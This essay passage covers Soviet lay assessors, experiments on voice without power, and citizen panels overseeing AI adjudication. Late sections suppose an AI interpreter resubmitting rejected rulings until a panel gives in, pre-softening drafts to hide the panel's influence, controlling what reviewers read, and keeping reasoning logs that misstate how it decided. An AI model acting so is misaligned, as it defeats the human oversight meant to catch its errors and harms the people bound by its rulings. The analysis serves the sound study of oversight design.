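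When lay people deliberate apart from the judge, he cannot steer their discussion, and the verdict is visibly theirs. In Russia this was enough to produce acquittals that panels of professional judges never gave, and in some years most of those acquittals survived despite the Supreme Court. But separation protects only the jury's deliberations. Prosecutors still decide what to charge, parliament decides which crimes juries may try, and professional judges decide whether an acquittal stands. Deliberating alone would have helped Soviet assessors a good deal in an ordinary burglary trial, but not in the cases that Stalin sent to the troikas, which no assessor ever saw.

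## Surveys and experiments on whether powerless participation wins acceptance

Assessors who rarely changed a verdict could still have helped the state if their presence made people more willing to accept the courts. There is almost no evidence from Soviet citizens on whether it did, some from China and post-Soviet Russia on similar questions, and a good deal from laboratory experiments in which people could give their views but not make the decision.

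### Soviet public opinion

The largest early source on what Soviet citizens thought is a set of interviews with refugees. Between September 1950 and May 1951, a Harvard team funded by the US Air Force collected nearly ten thousand questionnaires from former Soviet citizens in West Germany and Austria, then interviewed some of them at length. Brandenberger (2020), in *A Guide to Working with the Harvard Project*, counts 707 interviews with 331 people, including a few in New York. The specialised interviews covered the economy, family life, government, social class, nationality, the German occupation, partisan warfare and people's professions, but courts were not a listed topic.

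The refugees were also a poor sample of the Soviet public. Most were former prisoners of war, forced labourers, Nazi collaborators or people who had avoided being sent home. According to *Harvard Project on the Soviet Social System, 1950-1951* (Kluckhohn and Bahry, 1990), the team chose equal numbers from eight occupational groups, five age groups and both sexes, and preferred people who had left most recently. These quotas could not correct for the fact that nearly everyone in the sample had chosen not to go back.

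The transcripts may still be useful. Harvard has put them online, where anyone can search them for Russian words in Latin letters, including *zasedatel* (assessor). A refugee who mentioned the assessors unprompted while describing a trial must at least have noticed them.

Three decades later, the Soviet Interview Project questioned thousands of recent emigrants about politics, work and daily life, as Millar explains in *History, Method, and the Problem of Bias*. The resulting book covers "mobilized participation", or public activity that a government organises, and service as an assessor fits that description well. But no survey of Soviet citizens, at home or abroad, seems to have asked whether the assessors made them trust the courts more. Komorida (1989), in a Japanese study of Soviet trials, surveyed students in Tbilisi, but about their image of lawyers.

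In the late 1980s Soviet journalists and film-makers began to attack the courts openly, and their choice of targets is indirect evidence of how people saw the assessors. According to Fletcher's article in The New York Review of Books, the magazine *Ogonyok* exposed failings of the legal system in every issue, and a defendant Fletcher watched in Kiev took notes on a copy. The press complained about party officials who telephoned judges. Sverdlovsk newsreel studio's half-hour film *Case with Themis* (1989) follows a people's judge named Kudrin who resigned, left the Communist Party and went to work as a loader. The film includes a meeting with people's assessors but centers on the judge, presumably because viewers held judges responsible for what the courts did.

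By 1993 Russians viewed their courts with suspicion, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *In Russia, Jury Still Out on Trial by Jury*. Reformers told the newspaper that the only way to build trust was to involve the people. But assessors had already been sitting in Russian courts for 75 years. The reformers wanted juries and so had a reason to ignore the assessors, but they could hardly have argued this way if the public had seen the assessors as its representatives. This is fairly good evidence that the assessors had not made the courts popular, though they may have helped a little, since people might have trusted courts without them even less.

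A later poll suggests why any benefit would have been small. *Justice in Moscow?* (Hendley 2016) used a nationally representative survey from 2010, when most Russian trials no longer had lay judges. Most people who had been to court thought the decision in their case was just and the judge had treated them well, yet they had a lower opinion of the legal system than people who had never been to court. Litigants could evidently be satisfied with a professional judge alone, so satisfaction among Soviet litigants would not prove that assessors had contributed to it. And since good treatment in one case did not improve people's view of the courts in general, an assessor who impressed a litigant may have done little for the reputation of Soviet justice.

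### Litigants and the public in China

In a 2009 Chinese study by Zhang and Yu, cited by Xin He, 35.8 per cent of the general public had never heard of lay assessors. Only 7.5 per cent of legal professionals thought the institution worked well, while 66.7 per cent called it so-so and 25.8 per cent said it had no effect.

Assessors can make courts look democratic only to people who have heard of them, and 64.2 per cent of the public had. If those people had been as sceptical as the professionals, fewer than 5 per cent of all citizens would have thought that the assessors worked well. The true share was probably higher, because most citizens did not know what happened after a hearing. The government has also advertised the assessors heavily since then, so more people have probably heard of them.

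Soviet citizens probably knew more about their assessors than the Chinese public did about theirs in 2009, because workers elected assessors from among their colleagues at factory meetings. The professionals' low opinion of assessors is more likely to apply to the Soviet Union, where lawyers also saw them at work every day.

At the start of a trial at Court W in China, the judge introduced the assessors only by name. Xin He argues that litigants without a lawyer seldom knew why these silent people were there, while lawyers knew that only the judge mattered. A litigant who distrusted the judge also had little reason to trust assessors whom the court had picked and paid.

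Some assessors may have made the court look worse to the parties than a judge sitting alone would have. Judges told Xin He about assessors who took naps or played with their phones during hearings, left before the end, or tried to get a lift from the parties. The judges were explaining why assessors deserved no responsibility, so they had a reason to pick the worst examples.

Xin He expects that assessors improved the court's standing mainly where they mediated, because a settlement both sides accept tends to increase their confidence in the court. This is an inference, as the study did not survey litigants. It fits the Guangdong president's belief that panels with extra assessors calmed angry litigants. In both situations, the assessors did something the parties could see.

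### What assessors thought of the courts they served

Assessors were the hardest people to deceive about their influence, because they knew better than anyone outside the court's staff how little they might count. Machura surveyed assessors in the Rostov region for *Fairness, justice and legitimacy* (2003). Machura had presented a paper of the same name at a conference in Vancouver in 2002, so the survey dates from the last years of the mixed court, when Russia was replacing workplace elections with a random draw.

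Machura found that assessors who thought the verdicts were just and the professional judges were fair had a better opinion of Russia's courts as a whole. The assessors' experience of verdicts and judges only partly explained their opinion of the courts.

An assessor can consider a verdict just and a judge fair without having influenced either. Machura did not think the assessors had much power. Xin He quotes the 2003 article as concluding that assessors "hardly function as an independent counterbalancing force" under the Soviet or Russian system. The Rostov results therefore suggest that people can have little power on a panel and still respect the court, provided they agree with its decisions and the judge behaves well.

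The survey does not show that service itself increased trust. Assessors who already trusted the courts may have rated their own judge more favorably, and people who distrusted the courts may have avoided serving. Researchers could have used the random draw to test the effect of service by comparing citizens who were selected with similar citizens who were not, and asking both groups about the courts a year later.

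The Rostov assessors connected what they saw in court with the legal system as a whole, whereas most litigants in Hendley's survey did not, possibly because a litigant sees a single case and can dismiss it as good luck, while an assessor who sits for two weeks sees many and has better grounds for generalising.

Generalising can also damage a court's reputation. The retired justice official at Court W who objected to words a judge had falsely attributed to him told Xin He that he "felt incompetent as an assessor". He said he could have taken it easy if he had known nothing about how the judges behaved, but it happened in front of him. He had come to believe that the official claim that assessors supervised judges was empty.

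Another assessor at Court W worried that the parties believed all three members of the panel had made the decision. She thought she might have to share the blame for a wrong judgment and lose pension money. She therefore worked only with the two judges who explained their reasons to her, and the court called her less often as a result. A retired bureaucrat was calmer, reasoning that nobody could hold him responsible because the judge's superiors had approved every decision.

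One judge at the court regularly invited assessors to deliberate, as a matter of "basic respect", although he said they had never changed his mind. He may have been one of the two judges for whom the worried assessor was willing to work. An explanation from these judges was enough to bring her back, even though it gave her no more power than she had with the others.

Too few people served as assessors for their opinions to have much direct effect on the Soviet public. Even if 600,000 new assessors had been elected every two years in the 1960s and 1970s, only six million people would have served over the two decades, in a country of about 250 million. The actual number was lower because many served more than once. But assessors had families and workmates, and the nickname "nodders" suggests that some of them talked about their service.

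### Foreign visitors

In 1935 the British socialists Sidney and Beatrice Webb, the best-known foreign admirers of Soviet justice, called the Soviet Union a "multiform democracy" because its people took part in public life as citizens, producers and consumers. Its hundreds of thousands of lay judges fit that argument, but so did the soviets, trade unions and cooperatives, and the Webbs would probably have reached the same conclusion without the lay judges.

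D. N. Pritt, a British barrister and Labour member of parliament, attended the trial of Zinoviev and Kamenev in August 1936 and defended it in print as fair. His endorsement was probably among the most useful that Stalin's government received from abroad, and he gave it even though no people's assessors sat on the bench.

Half a century later, Fletcher was much more critical of Soviet courts but found the assessors' deference unremarkable. He compared them to American grand jurors, citizens who decide whether to approve criminal charges and usually go along with the prosecutor. He was more interested in whether the judge would defer to local party officials. He almost didn't see any assessors, because a guard shut the door of the first courtroom in his face and he had to argue his way into the second. He believed that trials should be public, so this treatment reflected worse on the courts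 for him than the silence of the two assessors.

### Speaking without deciding

Surveys can't easily separate the effect of taking part from the effect of a favorable result, because people who get what they want tend to praise the procedure. Experimenters can hold the result constant and change only who may speak. They have repeatedly found a voice effect, in which people judge a procedure fairer when they can speak, sometimes even when speaking can't change the result.

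In 1990 the psychologists Lind, Kanfer and Earley tested whether having a say makes a procedure seem fairer even when it cannot change the decision. They asked 179 undergraduates to perform a task to a goal that the experimenter set. Some could give their opinion before the experimenter set the goal, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still rated it fairer than those who had no say. A feeling of control over the decision explained only part of the benefit of speaking.

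Kleine, Langenbach and Zhurakhovska, in *How Voice Shapes Reactions to Impartial Decision-Makers*, measured people's reactions with money instead of ratings. They divided 264 participants in Cologne into groups of three. Two members of each group earned money by counting zeros in tables on a screen. One had to complete 12 tables at 150 units each and the other only four at 50, so the first earned 1,800 of the 2,000 total units. The third member, whose own pay for this part was fixed, then divided the 2,000 units, with the task of doing so fairly. The first worker's fair share could reasonably be 1,800 units based on money earned, 1,500 based on tables completed, or 1,000 based on an equal split.

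In one version, the worker with 12 tables told the decision-maker which division would be fair. In another, the worker could also add a message of up to 800 characters, and in the last the worker could say nothing. The experimenters then gave the worker another 1,000 units, worth five euros, and the worker could pass some to the decision-maker. The worker had to name a gift for each of 21 possible divisions before learning which the decision-maker had chosen. Workers who had been able to speak gave 90 per cent more on average than those who had not. They were more generous even when the division went against them, and naming a figure alone had as much effect as adding a message.

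The workers spoke before the decision and could have influenced it, so this study did not repeat the 1990 experiment. It does show that people may reward a decision-maker for listening even after an unfavourable result. However, the workers were only imagining the unfavourable divisions when they chose their gifts, and might have been less generous after a real disappointment. In an exploratory analysis, women accounted for most of the effect. That finding may not be replicated, but it could matter for courts like Court W, where three-quarters of the assessors were women.

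Even an assessor who asks no questions may approve of the court. In an experiment with 100 undergraduates, *Action or opportunity* found that having the opportunity to speak predicted how fair participants considered the procedure, while actually speaking did not. But the opportunity has to seem real. According to *Feeling heard*, people experience voice when they feel able to make their opinions known and believe that those in charge consider those opinions, whether or not they influence the decision.

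By this standard, many Chinese assessors had no voice at all. They signed the minutes of discussions that never took place, while even the students who spoke too late in the 1990 experiment got to say what they thought. The Soviet assessors who kept their disagreement to themselves are harder to judge. The law gave them a real chance to speak, and some may have respected the court for it, while others probably felt that the judge had left them no choice.

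### When speaking makes matters worse

Speaking can also raise hopes that the outcome then disappoints. People who give their opinion and are ignored may consider the outcome less fair than people who were never asked, which researchers call the frustration effect. The psychologist Robert Folger drew attention to it in 1977. In further experiments published in 1979, he and his colleagues found that a chance to speak usually made people more satisfied with an unfair share of a reward, but it could frustrate them instead when they learned that another participant also considered the share unfair.

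The word "nodders" may have had a similar effect on Soviet assessors. A weaver who lost an argument with a judge might have assumed that she had misunderstood the law. But if her colleagues had already told her that judges never listened, she had another explanation, which discredited the court.

Economists have found the same disappointment in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to share a sum of money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Kleine and colleagues review several such experiments. In one by Ong and colleagues, players who expressed an opinion to the experimenter were willing to accept less money than before, but players who expressed it to the proposer demanded more, apparently because the proposer could have given them what they wanted. Corgnet and Hernán-González found that people rewarded decision-makers who followed their suggestions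 and punished those who did not.

The decision-makers in these games kept whatever they did not give away. In Cologne the decision-maker gained nothing from either division, and voice helped even when the result was bad. If this difference matters, as Kleine and colleagues think, an ignored assessor's reaction would depend on why the judge seemed to be refusing. The assessor should have reacted like the workers in Cologne if he thought the judge was applying the law as best he could, but like the disappointed players in the ultimatum game if he thought the judge was protecting his record or obeying a telephone call.

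### From the laboratory to the courtroom

The experiments let people speak about decisions that affected them, whereas assessors spoke about other people's cases. Assessors had less to lose when the judge ignored them, so they may have been less frustrated than the participants in these experiments, but also less grateful for the chance to speak. Defendants could address a Soviet court whether or not it had assessors, so the two lay people beside the judge gave them more listeners, and perhaps more sympathetic ones, but no additional voice. The voice experiments therefore provide considerable evidence about how assessors might feel, but very little about how defendants or the public would.

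Most of these experiments also used Western participants, usually Americans. People who expect their superiors to consult them may feel more resentment at having no say, and value a token consultation less, than people who have never expected to be consulted.

Repetition is probably a bigger problem. The sessions in Cologne lasted about 90 minutes, and the participants had no earlier experience of the person judging their work. An assessor could find out over several cases whether the judge was listening, so a single experiment captures the assessor's first week in court better than the fifth. Suppose a new assessor thinks the judge is equally likely to listen or only pretend to, and that a judge who listens gives way in four disagreements out of ten, while one who pretends never does. After one refusal, the assessor should put the chance that the judge listens at about 38 per cent, and after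 five in a row, at about 7 per cent.

Whole societies can learn in the same way. A worker elected as an assessor in 1920 had little basis for judging the role, but one elected in 1980 had grown up hearing assessors called "nodders" and could start with the suspicion that earlier assessors had reached only after several disappointments. If so, assessors would have helped the courts' reputation more in the early years, when they may also have had more influence, than in later decades.

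### When a powerless panel should help or harm

Serving on a powerless panel should increase members' respect for the court if the judge asks for their opinion before giving his own, explains why he disagrees, and seems to have no stake in the result. It also helps if the members mostly agree with the verdicts, as the satisfied assessors in Rostov did. Under these conditions the panel could win acceptance for years even if its members never outvoted the judge.

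The same panel should do harm if its members discover that the judge had decided before they spoke or was following orders. The harm should be greater when they can compare experiences with other members, and when their signatures make them share the blame for decisions they did not make. The Soviet government created both of the latter conditions by sending assessors back to the same factories and making them sign every judgment.

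Assessors' satisfaction also depends on what the law promises them. Soviet constitutions gave assessors all the rights of a judge, which sounded impressive to outsiders but also made clear to assessors what they lacked in practice. An openly advisory panel would have disappointed its members less, but it would also have weakened the claim that the people judged. A government that gives lay judges a grander title to impress the public therefore also gives them more reason to resent being ignored.

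Defendants and the public see less of what happens between the judge and the panel, so a powerless panel can keep their trust for longer. But it can gain that trust only if they know who the lay members are and regard them as their representatives.

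## What carries over to citizen panels attached to AI adjudication

Suppose a community adopts a founding text that later generations may not amend. An AI system settles disputes about what the text means, and a panel of ordinary citizens sits with the system or confirms its rulings before they take effect. No such legal order exists, so the history of the assessors applies to it only by analogy. The analogy is strongest for weaknesses of the mixed court itself, such as deference to whoever knows the law, which also appeared in democratic Germany. It is weaker for those caused by the party's control over judges' careers, because an AI system has no career.

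### Proposals for AI interpreters of lasting rules

The most detailed proposal comes from Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*. They argue that with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, an institution could pursue fixed goals for millions of years. It might store those goals in one or more digital minds. When a dispute arose, the institution would start a fresh copy of such a mind, explain the situation and ask for a ruling. The copy would have had no experiences since its creation that could have changed its values.

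A fresh copy's answer still depends on what it is told. For important decisions, Finnveden et al. would therefore start many copies and give each a different summary, with the evidence and arguments in a different order. If the copies disagreed, the institution would know that the presentation was affecting the answer.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes a "Constitutional-AGI" that enforces a constitution and settles disputes about it. As its successors learned and changed, the institution would reload the original to check that they still had the same goals. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means instead of relying on the Supreme Court. A shorter version, Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, adds that the ghosts' views would be decisive.

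In both schemes, the check on an AI interpreter is another AI system. Citizens might still vote to change the rules, since *AGI and Lock-in* allows for institutions that resist all change except through a few approved means, such as democratic voting. But neither work gives citizens a role in individual rulings. Both works discuss what would be feasible and don't recommend locking in a particular constitution.

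These checks are meant to detect departures from the founders' intentions, but citizens are poorly equipped to do that. A panel that rejects a ruling sixty years after the founding may have noticed a misreading, or it may dislike what the text says. If its votes are binding, enough rejections based on dislike will amend the text in practice. Founders who want permanence therefore have a reason to keep the panel weak, even if they sincerely want citizens to take part.

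Other proposals let the public shape the rules instead. *Living constitutions* (2026) concerns the written principles that developers train AI models to follow. It proposes keeping commitments to human rights and democratic values relatively fixed and opening the more practical provisions to regular public revision. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) proposes an "AI Court" that would choose cases, interpret a public constitution for AI and set precedents. Developers of the largest models would have to train them on the constitution and the precedents.

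Even fixed rules leave much to interpretation. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that researchers have largely neglected ambiguity in the rules they give AI systems, and warns that the systems may apply those rules inconsistently. A panel that sees only one ruling cannot tell whether a different description of the same case would have changed how the system read the clause.

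### AI drafts and human signatures

Commercial arbitration is already fairly close to the imagined court. On November 3, 2025, AAA-ICDR (2025), the American Arbitration Association and its international division, launched an "AI arbitrator" for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone. According to AAA, the parties submit their claims and evidence, then check that the system has summarised them accurately. The system analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award with references to the record. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, revises it where necessary and issues the award. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration*, a law firm's client alert, adds that the scheme covers only low-value cases without complex issues, but the association plans to extend it to other industries and larger claims.

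The parties can check the summary, a safeguard that Soviet assessors lacked. Each side knows its own case and has a strong reason to look for omissions. Both must also agree to use the system, whereas nobody could opt out of a Soviet criminal court. The arbitrator's part is harder to judge, because the association's description does not show how often arbitrators change a draft. An arbitrator who issues a hundred drafts unchanged may have checked each one carefully or not at all.

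It can be hard to hold a human reviewer responsible for failing to review. In August 2026 a federal court in Nevada dismissed a lawsuit against a state judge whom a litigant accused of relying entirely on AI for a ruling. According to Reason's *Judge's Allegedly "Relying Wholly" on AI in Order* (2026), the court held, without deciding whether the accusation was true, that the judge was immune from the lawsuit because issuing a ruling is a judicial act. The litigant could still appeal in the state courts or seek disciplinary action against the judge.

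The European Union has tried to deal with the problem in advance. Its AI Act names automation bias, or excessive reliance on a machine's output, and requires human oversight of high-risk systems, according to *AI Literacy for Legal AI Systems* (2025). Banks (2026), in *Judges-in-the-loop?*, considers judges' skills, motives and biases and concludes that overseeing such systems is too big a task for judges alone. A panel of citizens with a few days' preparation would presumably find it even harder.

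Lay judges may already be voting on judgments that software helped write. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reports that China, which still has lay assessors, has introduced systems that help judges formulate judgments from past decisions. An assessor there could defer to a judge who is deferring to a program.

### How often people overrule machine advice

The best evidence against expecting citizen panels to approve whatever an AI recommends comes from research on risk scores, which estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a court date. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of this research, finds no sign that judges rely on the scores too much. In the first randomised field trial, of 1,891 cases, judges followed the recommendations 70 per cent of the time. Another study found that the scores' influence on judges declined over the years.

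Lay people also resisted advice from algorithms. In one laboratory experiment, participants who saw an algorithm's recommendation changed their own prediction in only 7 per cent of cases. In another, by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, participants were more accurate when they saw the recommendations, but would have been more accurate still if they had copied the algorithm.

Polish assessors outvoted the judge in about 6 per cent of deliberations. The judges in the field trial departed from the machine's score five times as often, but they had advantages that a citizen panel would lack. They were experienced professionals who knew things about the defendant that the score left out, and the decision was theirs alone. They also had only a number to disagree with, whereas an AI interpreter would give the panel a reasoned ruling on a legal text, which is much harder for a lay person to dispute than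 a prediction about someone's behaviour. Soviet assessors likewise argued more readily about what sentence to impose than about whether the evidence fitted an article of the code.

Frequent overruling is not necessarily useful either. In the field trial, judges who saw the scores misjudged reoffending about as often as judges who did not. In another study, of 62 judges, some did better than the algorithm when they overruled it and others did worse, partly because they jailed defendants with out-of-state addresses, which are a poor predictor of pretrial misconduct. How often a panel rejected recommendations would therefore be some evidence of its independence, but little evidence of whether it was catching mistakes.

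### Why a brief review may be enough to reassure the public

Even a reviewer who does very little can make an AI court seem fairer. In a 2022 study by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, Americans rated the same imaginary proceedings as fairer before a human judge than before an AI judge. A hearing or an understandable decision narrowed the gap. The study did not test a human working with an AI system.

In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) report two experiments with 7,651 participants. They compared sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who consulted an algorithm but kept the final say. Adding the human closed the gap in perceived fairness between human and algorithmic decisions, even when the human barely examined the recommendation. The gap closed fully among White and conservative participants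 but only partly among Black liberals. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed system acceptable.

In an earlier version of the work, which Tinbergen Institute's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (2025) summarises, participants were randomly assigned to read about either a thorough review or a brief one. Those who read about the brief review were therefore not deceived about how little the judge did, but they may not have thought of it as brief because they hadn't read about a longer one.

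This is better evidence for the facade theory than anything from the Soviet Union, where nobody seems to have compared public trust in courts with and without assessors. But the participants read about strangers' cases and had no experience of the court. Soviet citizens had decades to learn how assessors behaved, and called them "nodders". The reassurance seen in a single experiment might also wear off as people gain experience of the court.

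Other studies differ on whether human involvement makes AI decisions seem fairer. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026) found that people viewed joint human-AI decisions much like human ones and AI decisions as less fair. But *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) cites a study in which the chance to contest a decision made it seem fairer and human oversight had no detectable effect. None of these experiments tested a panel of citizens as the reviewer. Citizens might reassure people more than a judge would because they seem independent of the court, or less because they seem less competent.

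Ben Green warned in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that human oversight can legitimate flawed systems. A rule that requires oversight people cannot provide permits a government to use a bad algorithm without making it any better. Mona Sloane and her co-authors criticise "participation-washing", in which an organisation takes credit for involving the public but keeps control of the decisions. Although Green was writing about officials who check a machine and Sloane about the public whom developers consult, a citizen panel that confirms AI rulings would be open to both objections.

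### A ruling about water

An invented case shows where a panel could lose its influence. The founding charter of a river valley guarantees every household "a fair share of the common water". Sixty years later, during a drought, the water authority cuts off water to a camp of 300 seasonal farm workers. The workers complain, and the AI system rules that people who spend only five months a year in the valley do not form households under the charter. A panel of five citizens must decide whether to confirm the ruling.

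Lay people are quite well suited to deciding whether the workers form households, because it helps to know who cooks together, who raises children in the camp and who comes back every spring. The AI system may draw on far more law than the panel but have only a few documents about life in the camp.

Under the Soviet pattern, workplaces would nominate the panel and officials would approve the names. The largest farms might well put forward their managers. A random draw would prevent this, but it would still exclude seasonal workers if the authority drew the names from a register of permanent residents. The authority could also undo the draw later by inviting back only the most agreeable members, as Chinese courts have done.

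The system then writes a four-page summary of the case. It correctly states that the workers live in the valley "temporarily" but leaves out that some families have returned to the same huts for twenty years. Soviet assessors at least had a right to read the whole case file, though few saw it in time. If the panel receives only the summary, a careful reader will probably agree with the ruling.

Suppose the system's own summaries reveal the flaw in only one of every five mistaken rulings, and each of the five panel members has an even chance of noticing a flaw that the summary reveals. If members judge independently, a majority will notice a revealed flaw half the time, so the panel will stop 10 per cent of the mistaken rulings. If each member noticed revealed flaws four times in five, the panel would stop about 19 per cent. If the original members also read a summary by the workers' lawyer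 that revealed the flaw in four cases out of five, the panel would stop 40 per cent. In this example, a second source of information helps more than better panel members.

The second source could also be an AI system, as long as somebody else controls it. Another copy of the first system would probably share its mistakes. The panel could give each member a different summary and see whether they still agree, borrowing the method that Finnveden and his co-authors designed for digital minds. The workers should also be able to check the summary before the panel reads it, as the parties do in the construction cases.

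If three of the five members vote against the ruling, the charter might promise that their majority is binding, as it was under Soviet law. But their vote has little effect if the authority has already closed the valves and the panel is approving the decision after the fact, as assessors did in Shaanxi when they signed minutes late. The same is true if the system can reword a rejected ruling and resubmit it until a tired member gives in.

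The water authority can then appeal. Soviet appeals went to professional judges sitting without assessors. If the valley's appeals go to another copy of the same AI system, it will probably interpret the charter as the first copy did and restore the first copy's ruling. The workers would then have gained only a few weeks of water from the panel's majority vote. The panel's decision would be more secure if a second, larger panel had to agree before anyone could reverse it.

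### How an AI interpreter differs from a Soviet judge

An AI system has no salary or promotion to lose, so it could in principle accept a panel's objection without penalty. But its operator could recreate the pressure through training. If the operator treats every reversal on appeal as an error and trains the system to avoid reversals, the system will learn to make rulings that survive appeal, much as Soviet judges did.

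An AI adjudication system could keep far better records than any Soviet court. It could file a draft ruling before the panel met, and anyone could later compare the draft with the final version. Researchers could give the same case to ten different panels, or include a ruling with a deliberate mistake to see whether a panel rejected it. If the operator allowed it, they could measure the panel's influence without questionnaires or secret observers.

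The records could also be misleading. A system that had learned what panels reject might soften its drafts in advance, so the comparison would miss some of the panel's influence. And a log of the system's reasoning may not reflect how it reached the ruling, just as the minutes in Shaanxi did not record real discussions.

An AI interpreter could control the panel's information more completely than a Soviet judge could. Even passive assessors sat in the courtroom and saw the witnesses. A panel that meets online and reads only what the system has selected would have no independent impression of them. If its members needed a difficult point explained and asked the system, they would be relying on the same system they were supposed to check.

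The developer or operator may also have the kind of control that the Communist Party had over Soviet courts. *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), an essay by a professor of political economy, criticizes the constitution that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its model Claude because Anthropic also interprets and enforces it and can rewrite it whenever it likes. The essay acknowledges that the constitution tells Claude to resist illegitimate concentrations of power, including by Anthropic, but points out that nobody outside the company can enforce this. Lawfare also observes that AI constitutions do not come from a democratic process through which the governed could consent to them. Claude's constitution governs a commercial product and is not a system of law, but a court that ran on a company's model could depend on that company in the same way.

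Telephone law required someone to call a judge, who might refuse, complain or admit it years later in a survey. An operator could change an AI interpreter's instructions once and affect every later ruling, with no judge who could refuse or report it. At most, the panel would notice that the rulings had changed. But a secret change would be easier to prove than an old telephone conversation if outsiders held a copy of each version of the system and could rerun past cases on it.

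One system might also hear every case in the valley, so a misreading would affect everyone in the same position, whereas a Soviet judge's mistakes affected a single court. A panel's objection could have an equally wide effect. If the panel convinced the operator that the system had misread "household", it would help every seasonal worker whose case came later.

### The case for keeping a weak panel

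A panel that almost never wins a vote may still be worth having, because its members see things outsiders do not. Xin He would have learned much less about how the court in Shaanxi worked without assessors to interview.

*The Enlightened Absolutists* makes a similar case for outside witnesses. To guard against an AI dictatorship, it proposes that Anthropic set up an external board of five to seven members with guaranteed access to safety evaluations, deployment decisions and internal deliberations. The board could have the power to delay a model's release by 90 days pending an independent review. Even without that power, it could warn the public. A citizen panel would know much less about AI than such a board, but it too could report that the summaries it was given had left out important facts or that its objections never had any effect.

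Dissent can also reveal mistakes that the majority misses. Suppose each of five members independently recognises a mistaken ruling one time in ten. A majority will reject fewer than 1 per cent of mistaken rulings, but at least one member will object to 41 per cent of them. If the panel publishes every objection, lawyers and journalists can look into cases that the majority approved.

Many dissents would be false alarms. If each member also objects to one sound ruling in twenty, about 23 per cent of sound rulings will draw at least one dissent. If five rulings in a hundred are mistaken, a reviewer would have to examine about 24 disputed rulings to find two mistakes, which is not much better than choosing rulings at random. The members' reasons are therefore more useful than the number of objections. A dissent stating that families have lived in the same huts for twenty years gives the reviewer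 a specific claim to check.

For this to work, the panel in the valley would need the right to publish its dissents, which Soviet assessors lacked, and the right to describe how it received its information. The operator would also have to be barred from removing members for using these rights. The panel would not need a binding vote, so even founders who feared that citizens would rewrite the charter could accept these terms.

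A weak panel still does harm if people trust the court more because of it. Judging by the experiments, the workers' neighbours might consider the ruling fair simply because five citizens had confirmed it, and the operator could blame those citizens if it was wrong. If the panel can't publish its objections, the valley might be better off without it, since the rulings of an AI system acting alone would at least have to be defended without the citizens' signatures.
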